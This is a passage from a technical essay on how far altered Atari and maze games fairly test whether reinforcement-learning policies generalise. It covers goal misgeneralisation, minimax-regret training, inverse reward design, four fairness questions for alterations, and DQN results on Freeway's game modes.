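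Two variants did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other worked through the ten possible answers from most to least likely. If the first guess is wrong for a tenth of new pictures, repeating it loses an average of 2 points per picture, while working through the list loses at most 0.9. All three policies had the same training score, because none of them needed a second guess on the training pictures.

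The researchers then built LEEP, an algorithm that approximates the epistemic POMDP. It trains four policies with PPO on overlapping random selections of the training levels and penalises each for disagreeing with a combined policy, which gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. With 200 training levels, LEEP clearly beat ordinary PPO on new levels in three of the four Procgen games tested and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was below the untrained policy's score, a decline that LEEP avoided.

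LEEP can't work as intended in a fixed environment, because every random selection of levels contains the same single level. Its four policies therefore train on identical games and can differ only by chance. The definition of the epistemic POMDP still applies, but the posterior depends heavily on the prior. In toy Pong, the data can't change the relative probability of the ordinary game and the game that rewards matching the opponent's paddle.

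A policy could still benefit from gathering information during a test. Suppose the two games are equally likely and a test contains 20 rounds with the ball and paddle at different heights. A policy that always follows the ball wins all 20 in one game and none in the other, which averages 10. A policy that tries one rule in the first round and switches if it fails wins 19.5 on average. A network with frozen weights can do this if it carries a memory from one moment to the next. But DQN receives too few frames to remember which rule worked, and training on normal Pong would never reward this strategy, because both rules always work there.

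### Preparing for the worst case

Instead of assigning probabilities to environments, a designer can look for a policy that does reasonably well in all of them. The *regret* of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V$ is expected return. A *minimax-regret* policy makes the largest regret across the levels as small as possible. To train one, an adversary keeps selecting levels where the current policy falls furthest short, and the policy trains on those.

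*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares minimax regret training with ordinary training when most levels do not separate the intended goal from a rival goal. The paper calls a level *distinguishing* if a policy that is best for the rival goal can do badly on the intended one. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training. Returns range from 0 to 1, and training finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result.

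For ordinary training, the paper proves that if $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, training could find a policy that pursues the rival goal. Such a policy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, it would count as well trained even if it later lost half the available return on every distinguishing level it met.

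For minimax-regret training, the paper proves that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best result is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every mix of the levels considered. The adversary could have chosen any of those mixes, so the policy's regret on each can't exceed its worst-case regret. The proof assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in. In toy Pong, if the levels include both the ordinary game and the one that rewards matching the paddle, and the two look the same on screen, any fixed rule has high regret in one of them. A minimax-regret policy without memory then tosses a coin whenever the heights differ. The designer still has to decide which games to include in the set.

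The experiments used three small maze games in which a mouse collects things. The share of distinguishing levels was zero in some experiments and ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten in the others.

| Game | Intended goal | Rival goal | Share ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
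| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | About 10% |

Two of these shares are well above the 2% of levels with randomly placed coins that helped so much in CoinRun. Regret-based training usually needed a far smaller share. In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked at a share of 1%. The best method, which also made edited copies of high-regret levels, was robust in all three games even when the share was one level in 100,000.

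That last result relied on exact regret, calculated by solving each maze. Outside such simple games, a method usually has to estimate the best possible return from the scores agents have achieved so far. When it used such estimates on keys and chests, the same method did worse than ordinary training. High scores on the distinguishing levels were hard to reach by chance, so the adversary's estimates of regret were too low.

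Longer training helped only a little. In the dish game, ordinary training with one distinguishing level in a thousand gradually overcame the problem after 200 million steps. With fewer such levels, even 1.5 billion steps left it less robust than most regret-based methods were after 200 million. Whether a rare signal is enough can also depend on how the input is encoded. In the main experiments, the agent's input repeated the dish's position six times and gave the cheese's position only once. When the input gave the dish's position only once as well, ordinary training became fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels.

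It also matters that the adversary looks for high regret, not just low scores. When the researchers set it to minimise the score instead, it filled about 80% of its store with mazes where the mouse couldn't reach the cheese. No policy could do better in those mazes, so the one being trained learned nothing from them.

When training included no distinguishing levels, the regret-based methods failed too, unless the adversary could create such levels by moving the cheese. A fixed environment also lacks distinguishing levels. The paper assumes that designers can train on these levels once they find them, and that the reward is reliable there. Its results therefore suggest that a designer may need to add very few altered levels, but they don't show that a learner could do without them.

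### What the designer meant

An agent could also treat its reward as a clue to its designer's intentions. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) start by observing that designers choose a reward with particular training situations in mind. If two reward functions would have led to the same behaviour in those situations, the agent should treat them as equally likely to be what the designer wanted, whichever one the designer wrote down.

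"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer who rewards a robot for reaching a target and staying off the grass, using a training map that contains no lava. A penalty for lava would have made no difference in training, so the robot can't tell whether the designer would want one. Because it is uncertain and prefers to avoid risk, it goes around the lava in a new map. In another example, two sensors agree throughout training but disagree about some squares in the test, which look like grass to one sensor and like a target to the other. A robot that takes its reward literally heads for those squares, while the cautious robot goes to a target that both sensors recognise.

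In CoinRun, an agent can make a similar compromise by collecting the coin and then going to the end of the level. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) report how often different agents got a randomly placed coin.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule that keeps moving right | 55.5% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.1% |
| Agent that pursues both possible goals | 65.4% |
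| Agent told by a person which goal is right | 71.7% |

Hedging between the two possible goals helped, and a single answer from a person helped more. But the method is proprietary, and it isn't zero-shot, because the system looked at 50 of the altered levels, without rewards, to work out the two goals, and the agent that received the answer then trained further on altered levels.

Toy Pong allows no such compromise, because when the ball is high and the opponent's paddle is low, the agent has to move toward one or the other. A person would have little doubt that the designer meant it to follow the ball, since the point of the game is to hit it. A policy that follows a lazy opponent's paddle and misses the ball is therefore unfaithful, even though the learner couldn't have inferred this from the training record alone.

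### The designer's fault and the user's loss

A defender of the objection can reply that the designer is to blame for choosing an environment that left the goal undecided. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an experiment that supports this. An agent earns points for apples and loses points when monsters catch it, and it can pick up shields for protection. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters are nearly always around, so collecting shields is usually wise. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroys all the monsters and then keeps collecting shields it no longer needs, so it collects fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps didn't have this problem, so the designer could have prevented it by choosing longer training episodes.

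The reward in this experiment was correct throughout and never gave points for shields. If the designer made a mistake, it was in choosing the training situations, a choice that is much harder to check than a rule for awarding points. Blaming the designer is also less convincing when someone else supplied the only available environment, as with a standard Atari game.

The opposing reply is that the user is harmed no matter who is to blame. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent kept following it and its losses kept growing, even though its input included the rewards it was getting. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so competently pursuing the wrong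 goal was worse than having no competence.

Both replies can be right, because who made the mistake is a separate question from what happens when someone uses the policy. The designer may be responsible for the mistake, but that doesn't make the test result less accurate or less useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the policy. If anything, a designer who chose the environment badly needs a test on altered versions to discover the mistake.

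The user's loss justifies a test only if users are likely to meet the change being tested. A delivery robot may well have to cross a road where the traffic has stopped, but nobody depends on a program to guide a chicken past stopped cars in the Atari game Freeway. Testing on altered Atari games is useful mostly for what people can learn about training methods that are also used elsewhere.

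## Which alterations make a legitimate test

The objection is stronger against some alterations than others. Making the coloured cars in Freeway black doesn't change how the game should be played, but if a game's bonuses become penalties, the player should avoid what it used to collect. Whether an alteration makes a legitimate test depends partly on what it changes, but mostly on the answers to four questions about it.

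### What an alteration can change

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Appearance | Every car in Freeway is black |
| Starting state | The player in Amidar begins somewhere else on the board |
| Layout | Ms. Pac-Man has a different maze |
| Dynamics | The ball in Breakout drifts as it moves |
| Other agents | The opponent in Pong stands still after hitting the ball |
| Effects of actions | The player in Boxing can punch with only one arm |
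| Reward | The player in Seaquest earns reward for rescuing divers |

Kirk and colleagues use four coarser categories: changes to the state, the agent's observations, the dynamics and the reward. Of the 55 environments they list for testing generalisation, 42 vary the state, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. None varies the reward alone. Changes to the state and observations are more common partly because moving or redrawing objects takes less work than building adjustable physics. An environment with a varying reward also needs a way to tell the agent its current goal.

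The category of an alteration isn't enough to determine whether a test is fair. Recolouring the ball in Pong to match the background changes only the appearance, but it makes the game nearly unplayable.

### Four questions

1. Does one policy exist that does well on both versions?
2. Can the agent observe what changed?
3. Is the altered task no harder than the original?
4. Did the experimenter fix the alteration in advance, or search for one until this policy failed?

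The first two questions come from Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*. They argue that a benchmark should have a single policy that is optimal on every training and test version, and that the agent should receive all the information it needs to choose the best action. Image recognition meets this condition automatically, because a picture of a dog still shows a dog after someone brightens it. Reinforcement learning may not meet it, because the agent may not observe what was changed. In many simulated robot tasks, the agent observes the position and speed of each joint but not the strength of gravity. If an experimenter changes gravity, the same observation calls for different actions in the two versions.

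Optimality on both versions is a stricter condition than most tests need. A looser one allows a policy to fall short of the best possible return by a margin $\varepsilon$:

$$J_A(\pi) \geq J_A^* - \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad J_B(\pi) \geq J_B^* - \varepsilon$$

Here $J_A$ and $J_B$ are the expected returns on the original and altered versions, and the starred values are the best possible. Suppose a robot scores 10 minus the square of the error in how hard it pushes, and the right push is 2 in low gravity and 4 in high gravity. No single push is best in both, but a push of 3 scores 9 in each, so one policy does well on both if $\varepsilon$ is at least 1. A robot trained only in low gravity will push 2 and score 6 in high gravity. Blaming its policy for that score would be unfair, since the policy can't observe gravity and was rewarded more in training for a push of 2 than for a push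 of 3.

Irpan and Song describe a general remedy, which they consider impractical, of adding the version's settings to the agent's observations. A policy could then read the strength of gravity and adjust how hard it pushes. But this only works if training includes several versions. In a fixed environment the settings never change, so the policy can't learn how to respond to them. Making the change visible is therefore enough for a fair test only if the policy can play well without using that information, or if it could learn in training what the information means.

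The third question matters because a policy may score lower on an altered version simply because that version is harder, so Blüml and colleagues test mainly on simplifications. But an alteration can make survival easier and points scarcer. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to her joey and earns points along the way, partly by punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts. A PPO agent trained on the normal game scored 1,838 points there and 0 in the altered version, where an agent trained without the dangers also scored 0. People scored far more than before, so the change made the task easier for a player heading for the joey but harder for a learner that depends on frequent small rewards.

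The fourth question concerns luck. Suppose a policy has a 5% chance of failing on any given harmless alteration, independently of the others. An experimenter who tries 50 alterations has a 92% chance of finding at least one failure, and reporting only that one would make a fairly robust policy look fragile. Blüml and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when they compared agents with people, because they picked 15 alterations on which most agents' scores fell and on which they expected people to do at least as well as before. Those failures are real, but they can't show how often agents fail on harmless changes in general. The wider set of about 30 alterations across 17 games is a better guide. Every agent's average dropped there too, though IMPALA's stayed above expert human level.

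Searching for alterations that make a policy fail is reasonable when the aim is to find its weak points before someone relies on it. Experimenters should report how many alterations they tried. An alteration found by searching with one policy is a fair test of a later policy, because the experimenter chose it before that policy existed.

### States that training could not produce

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) classifies test situations by whether the agent could have met them in training. *On-policy* states are those the trained policy visits with more than some small probability. The other reachable states are *off-policy*. *Unreachable* states are those no policy would visit from the normal start, but they must still be states of the game, so a screen of random pixels doesn't count.

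Witty and colleagues call good performance in these three sets repetition, interpolation and extrapolation. To do well in a set, an agent must choose near-optimal actions and predict its future reward accurately. They point out that an agent could pass the first two tests with a lookup table, if it explored enough to visit every reachable state and stored the best action for each. Few people would call that generalisation. Testing whether the agent has learned more than such a table therefore requires unreachable states.

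They tested this on Amidar, in which the player walks along a grid of lines, earns points for each segment it covers for the first time, and must avoid five enemies. The researchers wrote their own copy of the game so that they could edit it, and trained an improved version of DQN. To produce off-policy states, they let the agent take over in the middle of games begun by people or by other agents, or made it take 10 or 20 random moves. To produce unreachable states, they made one of five changes before the game began:

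- removing between one and four enemies
- moving one enemy up to 20 steps along its path
- adding one line segment to the board
- marking between one and four segments as already covered
- starting the player in a random place.

The agent did worst after the last two changes. It mostly stood still, and it often lost without covering any segments. In one example, marking one segment as covered cut its reward by about a factor of ten, although this left the agent with less to do. The state was unreachable only because the game always starts with an empty board and the enemies move on a fixed timetable, and the same board would have looked ordinary a few moments later.

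These alterations do well on the four questions. "Cover the remaining lines and avoid the enemies" works in both versions, and every change is visible. The researchers also drew the details at random within limits they set, so they did not pick cases to defeat this agent. To check difficulty, they trained a new agent under each condition. In four of the five conditions, the new agents earned between 74% and 94% of the original agent's reward. With enemies removed, the new agent earned only 14%, even though fewer enemies should mean less danger. DQN evidently had trouble learning from those games, so this check doesn't measure difficulty alone.

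The exploration results suggest that training can help an agent even in states it couldn't reach in the training environment. Agents that began each training game with 50 random moves earned almost twice as much as the standard agent under all five changes. *Explore-Go* (2024) offers an explanation. If an agent always sees a certain background colour when the best move is down, it may come to rely on the colour. If exploration also takes it to states where the best move is down against other backgrounds, it is more likely to learn a rule that ignores colour, and that rule may also work against a background it has never seen. Exploration can't help when the correlation is part of the environment, as with the opponent's paddle in Pong.

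Witty and colleagues exclude changes to the game's dynamics from their definition of generalisation and treat them as transfer learning. They reason that after an unusual start, the agent can work its way back to familiar states, whereas under new dynamics it might never see one again. Stopping the cars in Freeway would fall outside their definition because it changes how the game moves from one state to the next. That seems too strict for judging fairness, since a change in dynamics can leave the right way to play intact, as stopping the cars does. The first question sorts these cases better because it is about the policy the rules require rather than the rules themselves.

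### How far the test lies from the training versions

Kirk and colleagues call a test *IID* (independent and identically distributed) when the training and test versions come from the same source, as in Procgen. Some IID protocols train the agent on all levels except a few held out for testing. A test on an altered version of a fixed environment is out-of-distribution.

If the experimenter can set each feature directly, they can also distinguish new combinations of familiar values from new values. Suppose an agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and also with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. Setting both to 0.5 tests a new combination, while setting friction to 0.2 tests a value outside the training range. Kirk and colleagues expect new combinations to be easier than new values, and they expect new values to be hardest when the feature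 has no natural order, like a choice of background picture.

In a fixed environment each feature has only one value, so changing a feature always gives the policy a value it never saw in training. Kirk and colleagues write that there is "no reason to expect" standard methods to generalise correctly to entirely unseen values, and that success will require prior knowledge, strong inductive biases or some adaptation during the test. Benchmarks that train on a single version therefore tend to change only the appearance. A test that standard methods will probably fail can still be a sound way to compare them with other methods, so Kirk and colleagues' prediction does not show that the test is unfair, though defenders of the objection could cite it.

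### Writing the requirements first

An experimenter can fix alterations in advance by writing down what a competent player should be able to do and building the tests from that. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018), in *TOYBOX*, did this for Breakout, using an editable copy of the game. They set three requirements:

- The agent can quickly remove any single remaining brick.
- It can return the ball whatever the angle of the first launch.
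- It quickly opens a tunnel through the bricks, so that the ball bounces around above them and removes many at once.

They trained two agents with PPO, one for 10 million steps and one for 50 million. In normal play, the agents averaged 407 and 777 points, respectively, out of a possible 864. They repeated each test 30 times, giving the agent one life and up to four minutes of playing time.

The agents met the second requirement fairly well. The longer-trained agent cleared the whole level at least once for nearly every launch angle, even though some of the angles may never have come up in training. Both agents scored nothing when the ball started out horizontally, but no policy could have scored, because a horizontal ball bounces from side to side and never reaches the paddle. That part of the test therefore doesn't measure the agents' ability.

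Results on the first requirement were mixed. The agents removed some bricks in about 20 steps and took around 400 for others, with no obvious pattern. They failed the third requirement. When the researchers gave them boards with a tunnel complete except for one brick, the agents kept sending the ball to their usual places, which were the right side of the screen for the agent trained for 10 million steps and the centre for the other.

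A player can clear a Breakout board without tunnelling on purpose, so an agent can fail the tunnel test and still play Breakout well. But the failures do count against the suggestion by DQN's creators that a strong Breakout agent learns to exploit tunnels, since these two agents had learned no such general skill. Foley and colleagues similarly accept that overfitting is perfectly reasonable if an agent will only ever play its training game, but they want tests when researchers claim that it can reason or generalise.

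### Applying the questions to real cases

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) describe Vicarious's altered Breakout games in *Schema Networks*. Besides raising the paddle and adding a wall, they built three more versions. In "random target", when the ball hits any brick in a group, the whole group disappears and reappears elsewhere. "Juggling" has no bricks, and the player loses points for dropping any of three balls. "Half-negative bricks" uses bricks of several colours, some of which lose the player a point when hit, and puts the good and bad ones on opposite sides.

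| Version of Breakout | A3C, picture only | A3C, picture and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Not reported | Not reported | 36.3 |
| Raised paddle | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Random target | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Juggling | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |
| Half-negative bricks | −3.8 | 1.6 | 5.8 |

The Schema Network's scores are good evidence that one set of learned rules can handle several of these games. It trained only on a smaller Breakout, except for the version with half-negative bricks, which had separate training. It played the juggling version almost perfectly. The evidence about A3C is weaker. It trained for 200,000 frames, a thousandth of a typical Atari run, and without its score on standard Breakout, readers can't tell how far its score fell. When A3C received only the image as input, it averaged 0.6 with the raised paddle,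 but the standard deviation was 20, so some games must have gone quite well.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) proposes more drastic changes. In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. Lake and colleagues imagine asking someone to get the lowest possible score, to get as close as possible to 300 points without going over, to beat a friend only narrowly, or to touch every floe exactly once. People can attempt any of these straight away.

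The table applies the four questions to these cases and to three alterations from HackAtari. Some of the answers are matters of judgement.

| Alteration | One policy for both? | Change observable? | No harder? | Fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, raised paddle | Yes | Yes | About the same | Not stated |
| Breakout, wall in the middle | Yes | Yes | Slightly harder | Not stated |
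| Breakout, half-negative bricks | Yes | Yes, and training showed what the colours mean | About the same | Not stated |
| Breakout, random target | Yes | Yes | Harder | Not stated |
| Breakout, juggling | Yes | Yes | Harder | Not stated |
| Frostbite, new goal | Only if the policy receives the goal | Yes for a person who hears it, no for DQN | Depends on the goal | Yes |
| Freeway, all cars black | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
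| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | Yes | Yes | About the same | Picked for the human study after most agents failed |
| River Raid, restricted firing | Doubtful | Only from missiles that fail to appear | Doubtful | Not stated |

The raised paddle is a strong test because the task is the same, with the paddle a few pixels higher. Random target and juggling require aiming at one spot and choosing which of several balls to save first, skills that ordinary Breakout hardly exercises. A policy could have learned Breakout well and still do badly at both.

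Recolouring objects is a fair test as long as they remain visible. Lake and colleagues predicted that changing the colour or appearance of objects would have "devastating consequences" for DQN. Delfosse and colleagues later measured a milder effect with PPO in Freeway. Making all the cars black reduced the agent's average by about a fifth, from 31.4 crossings to 24.6. An agent trained with black cars made 32.7 crossings, so the new colour didn't make the road harder to cross.

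The new maze in Ms. Pac-Man hurt performance more. The PPO agent's score fell from 2,312 points to 456, while an agent trained on the new maze scored 2,228. Eating the dots and avoiding the ghosts works in both mazes, and the walls are visible on the screen. The first agent had apparently learned routes through one maze rather than how to navigate mazes in general.

Restricted firing in River Raid is a much weaker test because it changes both what the fire button does and how the player scores. The player flies a jet along a river and normally scores by shooting targets. In the altered version, the jet can fire only at obstacles it can't avoid, and it earns points by dodging enemies. A policy that always dodged would give up most of its points in the original game, and one that did well in both would have to detect that its missiles weren't appearing and switch tactics. Normal River Raid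 doesn't train a policy to do this. The one-armed version of Boxing has a similar problem, and people do worse at it too.

### Changing the reward without saying so

An unannounced change of reward is unfair as a zero-shot test, for a reason that goes beyond difficulty. Suppose the altered version looks and behaves exactly like the original but pays reward $r'$ instead of $r$. A frozen policy that sees only the picture will visit the same states and take the same actions as before. Its return in the altered version is

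$$J'(\pi) = \sum_s d_\pi(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r'(s,a)$$

where the weights $d_\pi(s)$ are the same as in training. The experimenter could have calculated this from recordings of the original game, so the test reveals nothing new about how the policy behaves. If $r' = -r$, then $J'(\pi) = -J(\pi)$. A policy that scored 20 now scores −20, and one that scored 0 still scores 0. The test ranks the policies in reverse order and penalises the best ones for having learned what their training taught.

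Kirk and colleagues note that when the reward varies, a single policy often needs some indication of the goal to solve every version. Lake and colleagues' players are told the goal in words. DQN has no input for words, so giving it a new Frostbite goal without retraining it would test an ability that its design rules out. Lake and colleagues discuss the related objection that people bring years of experience to the game while DQN starts from nothing. They agree, and reply that this is their point, because a machine that learns as people do would also need prior knowledge. That is a fair criticism of DQN's design, but a low score on an unannounced goal still isn't evidence that DQN misunderstood the old one.

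The half-negative bricks are an example of a fair test that involves the reward. During training, six colours of brick gave a point and two took one away, with the bad bricks in random places. The test kept these values and changed only the arrangement, so an agent that had learned what the colours meant had the information it needed to aim for the good side.

Experimenters can also announce a change directly if the agent reads text. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the actions available to language-model agents, using either synonyms or meaningless symbols, and kept a written description of what each action did. On an online shopping task, one model that had trained on recordings of successful sessions fell from 61 points to 4 with synonyms and 3 with symbols. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, rose from 46 to 56 with synonyms and 51 with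 symbols, so the new names didn't make the task harder for every model. The symbols may have made it harder for some, since GPT-5-mini fell from 36 to 1 with them.

### Tests with no right answer

Some alterations leave the policy's correct behaviour undefined. For example, an agent trained to go to a yellow line might have to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. "Go to yellow things" and "go to lines" are both reasonable readings of its training task. Kirk and colleagues describe features like this colour and shape as linked, and an agent that only ever sees them linked can't learn that they vary independently.

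The choice therefore shows the agent's preference. It can reveal a good deal about the agent's inductive bias, as the earlier experiments on colour and shape did, but counting either choice as an error would be arbitrary. A designer could make one choice correct by stating in advance that the agent should choose by shape. The result would then show whether the agent's bias happened to suit the designer's purpose.

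Training in CoinRun also left the goal ambiguous, but the reward was always for reaching the coin, even after the coin was moved. The altered levels therefore have a correct behaviour under the original rules, and an agent that runs past the coin earns less reward.

### Changes that should alter the action

Most of the alterations discussed so far test whether a policy keeps playing well when something irrelevant changes. A policy can pass such a test by ignoring its input. In Freeway, for example, changing the colour of the cars would not affect a policy that always moved up.

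*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in robots that follow instructions such as "pick up the bowl". An object held near the camera on the robot's wrist often drew the arm away from the object it was supposed to fetch. With a standard training method, the robot went for the distracting object in 68% of trials. Removing the wrist camera reduced this to 12%, but the robot then found the right object in only 48% of trials, down from 88%, and its success on ordinary tasks fell from 42% to 26%.

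Their solution is to pair two kinds of edit. A *null edit*, such as placing an object out of the arm's way, should leave the action unchanged. A *causal edit*, such as naming a different object, should change the action by a known amount. Let $R$ be the average size of the policy's unnecessary response to null edits, relative to the size of the correct action. Let $S$ be the share of the required change that the policy makes after causal edits. With both limited to the range from 0 to 1, the combined score is

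$$GF = \frac{2S(1-R)}{S + (1-R)}$$

This score is high only if the policy's behavior stays the same when it should and changes when it should. A policy that ignores its input has $R = 0$ but also $S = 0$, so it scores zero.

The toy version of Pong shows how the pairing separates policies. In its two training positions, the ball and the opponent's paddle are level. Moving only the paddle from one of these positions is a null edit, and moving only the ball is a causal edit. Let $R$ and $S$ be the shares of null and causal edits, respectively, that change the policy's move.

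| Policy | $R$ | $S$ | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the ball | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Follow the paddle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Up if either is high | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always up | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For "follow the paddle", the formula gives 0/0, which counts here as zero. If a test moved only the opponent's paddle, "always up" and "follow the ball" would both get perfect scores.

Liu and colleagues checked the combined score against failures in real robot trials, using 36 trained policies. The score's rank correlation with avoiding those failures was 0.72, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success. Stability under null edits alone had a correlation of 0.44 and ranked the robot without a wrist camera above the standard one. Their training method, which adds distracting objects, more detailed instructions and relabelled recordings of failed attempts, reduced wrong choices to 20% while the robot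 still found the right object 90% of the time.

For Atari games, this suggests pairing each harmless change with one that requires a different move. An experimenter who recolours the cars in Freeway could also put a car in the chicken's path and check whether the chicken waits or goes round.

### Game modes and purpose-built alterations

Farebrother and colleagues tested DQN using the modes and difficulty settings that came with many Atari cartridges. Game designers chose these settings decades ago for human players, so nobody can accuse the experimenter of picking changes that would defeat a particular algorithm. The designers also had good reason to make every mode playable.

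But the designers didn't create the modes as experiments. Under Kirk and colleagues' classification, the modes vary the dynamics, the appearance and the state, and if several of these change together, we can't tell from a drop in score which one caused it. Blüml and colleagues add that the built-in variations make some games harder. A policy that fails on a harder mode may have learned the right approach and lack only the speed or precision it requires.

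Purpose-built alterations avoid both problems, because an experimenter can change one thing at a time and choose changes that make the game no harder. They can also target a suspected shortcut, as the lazy opponent does in Pong. But the experimenter also has more freedom to choose, deliberately or not, the changes that give a striking result. Blüml and colleagues warn of the opposite risk, that researchers may tune their agents to HackAtari's alterations once the collection becomes popular. They also acknowledge that HackAtari has no common scale of difficulty, so a drop in performance on one alteration is hard to compare with a drop on another.

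Technical side effects are another risk. HackAtari overwrites the console's memory, which can hold the same fact in more than one place. Pong, for example, stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two memory cells, and changing the wrong one has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next step. Toybox avoids this by rebuilding the game, but Foley and colleagues admit that a copy can hardly reproduce every bug in the original's physics.

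Some alterations combine the advantages of both approaches. Ms. Pac-Man has several mazes, but a player normally sees the others only after clearing the first. HackAtari can start the game in one of these later mazes, so the experimenter changes only when the agent meets a maze that the game's designers drew.

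## What the altered score is compared with, and what each comparison shows

Even when the alteration is fair, a low score can have several explanations. The altered game may offer fewer points, this particular policy may play badly, or the algorithm may produce policies that all fail in the same way. People have drawn at least five conclusions from such failures, and each needs its own comparison.

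| Conclusion | What to compare the altered score with |
|---|---|
| The policy depends on feature X | The same policy's score on the original game, with only X changed |
| The policy is unfit for use where X varies | A random player and the best constant action on the altered game, and the score the user needs |
| The learning algorithm tends to produce such policies | Altered scores of policies trained the same way from several seeds |
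| The algorithm cannot learn the altered game | Agents trained on the altered game |
| The agent lacks understanding | No single score is enough |

The best constant action is the joystick position that gives the highest score when held for the whole game. In Freeway, that is presumably "up".

The conclusions are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, but evidence for one may not support the next. For example, PPO agents trained on normal Pong played poorly against the lazy opponent, but PPO learned that version easily when trained on it.

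### DQN on the other modes of Freeway

In 2018, Farebrother and colleagues published results for the same few games that include all of these comparisons except the one with a random player. The results no longer show what deep reinforcement learning can do, since DQN was already an old algorithm then, but they are still a good example of how each comparison changes the meaning of a score.

The researchers trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default mode of four games, froze the policies and ran each for 100 games in other modes. They repeated the training five times and averaged the results. In Freeway's mode 1, some vehicles are buses, some lanes have more traffic and everything moves faster. In mode 4, vehicles change speed as they drive.

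They also trained DQN with *regularisation*, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. They combined a penalty on large weights with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Finally, they *fine-tuned* some networks by continuing their training in the new mode.

| Player | Default mode | Mode 4 | Mode 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN trained on the default mode | 31.4 | 15.8 | 0.2 |
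| Best constant action | 23.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| DQN trained from scratch on the tested mode | 31.4 | 29.9 | 4.8 |
| DQN trained on the default mode with regularisation | 25.9 | 20.6 | 5.8 |
| Regularised network, fine-tuned on the tested mode | – | 32.2 | 25.4 |

The frozen policy made 15.8 crossings in mode 4, about half the 31.4 it made in the default mode. The retrained agent made 29.9 in mode 4, so difficulty accounts for perhaps 1.5 of the 15.6 lost crossings. But the retrained agent had practised in mode 4 and the frozen policy had not, which is the basis of the objection. The gap between 15.8 and 29.9 measures the effect of that missing practice, though it doesn't show whether a better learner could have done without it.

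In mode 4, the frozen policy made twice as many crossings as a player who just holds the joystick up, so it still responded usefully to the traffic. In the default mode, holding the joystick up earns almost three quarters of DQN's score, so a high score on normal Freeway was already weak evidence of skill at avoiding cars.

It is less clear which feature the policy depended on. The paper's main text describes mode 4 as the default game with cars that speed up and slow down, which would suggest the policy relied on steady speeds. A caption describes it as mode 1 with changing speeds, which would also add buses, extra vehicles and faster traffic. The fall in the constant-action score from 23.0 to 7.5 fits the caption better. If the caption is right, several features changed at once, and the policy's drop in score can't be attributed to any one of them.

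### Why a failed retraining is a poor excuse

The frozen policy scored 0.2 in mode 1, and an agent trained there from scratch averaged only 4.8. Holding the joystick up earns 5.0, so the mode's difficulty can't explain a score of 0.2. The policy must have been doing something that kept the chicken from the top, such as waiting for a gap that never looked right. All five training runs did badly, which suggests that DQN tends to produce this failure.

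The runs behind the 4.8 average also varied widely. Their standard deviation was 9.3, roughly what we would expect if one run in five learned to cross more than 20 times and the others hardly crossed at all. Farebrother and colleagues note that rewards are very sparse in this mode. An agent that starts with random moves may almost never reach the top, so it has little to learn from.

"Generalization and Regularization in DQN" describes the from-scratch score as, in theory, an upper bound on what DQN can achieve in a mode, but it wasn't one in mode 1. The regularised policy scored slightly higher there without any training in that mode, and fine-tuning raised its score to 25.4, with very little variation between runs. Doubling the training from scratch to 100 million frames raised the average only to 7.5, so the fine-tuned agent's greater total experience doesn't explain its lead. DQN can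 therefore learn mode 1, though it usually failed to do so from random weights in the time allowed.

The score of 25.4 shows that this kind of network can play mode 1, but it isn't a zero-shot result, so it can't be credited to the frozen policy. It suggests that a zero-shot score can miss useful learning. Even the unregularised network, which had scored 0.2, reached 22.5 after fine-tuning. Farebrother and colleagues think its earlier training left it with a tendency to go up, so it found rewards sooner. The tendency can't have been strong, or the frozen policy would have done about as well as the constant action. But 0.2 crossings a game is still about one reward every five games, which may have been enough to start learning.

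The regularised policy's score of 5.8 is well above 0.2, but hardly differs from the 5.0 for holding the joystick up. A policy could have scored 5.8 just by choosing up more often. Mode 4 gives better evidence of skill, because there the regularised policy made 20.6 crossings, against 7.5 for holding the joystick up.

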